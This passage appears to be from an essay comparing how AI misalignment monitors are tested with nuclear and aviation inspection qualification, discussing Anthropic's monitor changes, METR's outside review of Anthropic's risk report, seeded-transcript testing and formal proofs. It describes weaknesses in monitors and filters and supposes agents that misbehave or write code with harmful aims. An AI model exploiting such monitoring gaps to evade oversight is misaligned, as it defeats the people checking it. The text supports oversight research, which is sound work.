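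Anthropic changed its monitor while Mythos Preview was already in internal use, replacing the version that gave direct verdicts with one that reasoned first. It also regularly updates the filters that remove false alarms, but doesn't measure how each update affects the catch rate. ENIQ would treat each of these as a technical change that needs assessment. Aviation's DO-330 would probably also require evidence of how developers specified and built the filters, because people can skip the flags that the filters remove.

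The frozen version should cover the whole chain, including the monitor's parameters, its instructions, the flagging threshold, the filter and the program that writes summaries. A small edit to the instructions may change the results as much as a new model would, just as leaving out one image-preparation step reduced the Oak Ridge network's detection rate to zero.

Rerunning a set of seeded transcripts after each change would take hours rather than months, so frequent updates are a poor reason to skip requalification. Keeping the test current is harder, because transcripts from an old model may no longer resemble those from a new one. Someone has to supply new cases regularly and, as with crack detectors, withhold some of them from the developer.

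### METR's outside review

AI developers have begun to invite outside reviewers, who so far have less authority than a nuclear qualification body. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covering risks from the agents they use internally.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR reviewed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026). METR's best guess was that the conclusion was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

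METR nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. It had read an internal version, and examples missing from the public one led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This matters to anyone who relies on published catch rates, because monitoring can score well on seeded transcripts and still have poor coverage or weak follow-up, which outsiders can't detect from the score alone.

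The reason for METR's agreement matters because a safety case that depends on a model's limited abilities weakens with each more capable model, unless the monitoring improves too. Similarly, an aircraft's inspection interval becomes too long if cracks begin to grow faster.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. They ran no blind trial for it. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, though it removed none, and METR says the company's feedback did not change its conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews. A European qualification body also reads the applicant's written case, but it can then demand a trial and withhold the certificate.

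### Cheaper tests and answers that software can check

In some respects, AI monitors are easier to test than crack detectors. Testers can run a trial with 3,000 independent flaws in text, which would be impractical in steel. They can give the same transcripts to ten monitors, or restart an agent from the same point a hundred times to see how often it misbehaves, whereas they can't regrow the same crack. Harmless transcripts are also plentiful, so developers can precisely measure how often a monitor flags ordinary work.

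Many variations of a few scenarios may add little evidence, just as altered copies of a few cracks may add little when testing an inspection system. Testers benefit most from the ease of producing scenarios when they use it to cover different kinds of misbehaviour, longer tasks and unfamiliar tools.

Software can also check some outputs directly, without judging whether the model that produced them was trustworthy. Anthropic runs automatic tests on new code for its computer systems. If two machines should not be able to communicate, for example, a test checks that they can't. A test like this doesn't share a language model's blind spots, so it provides a check independent of a monitor that reads the code.

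A model can write a program together with a formal proof that the program has some property, and a small checking program can verify each step of the proof. The proof covers every possible input, which ordinary testing can't do for most nuclear safety software, and it holds even if the model that wrote it had a harmful aim. But it establishes only the stated property. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, and the proof would be correct. People still have to check that the specification also requires the output to contain the original items. For many tasks that agents perform, such as judging whether a research result is convincing, nobody has a specification precise enough for a proof.
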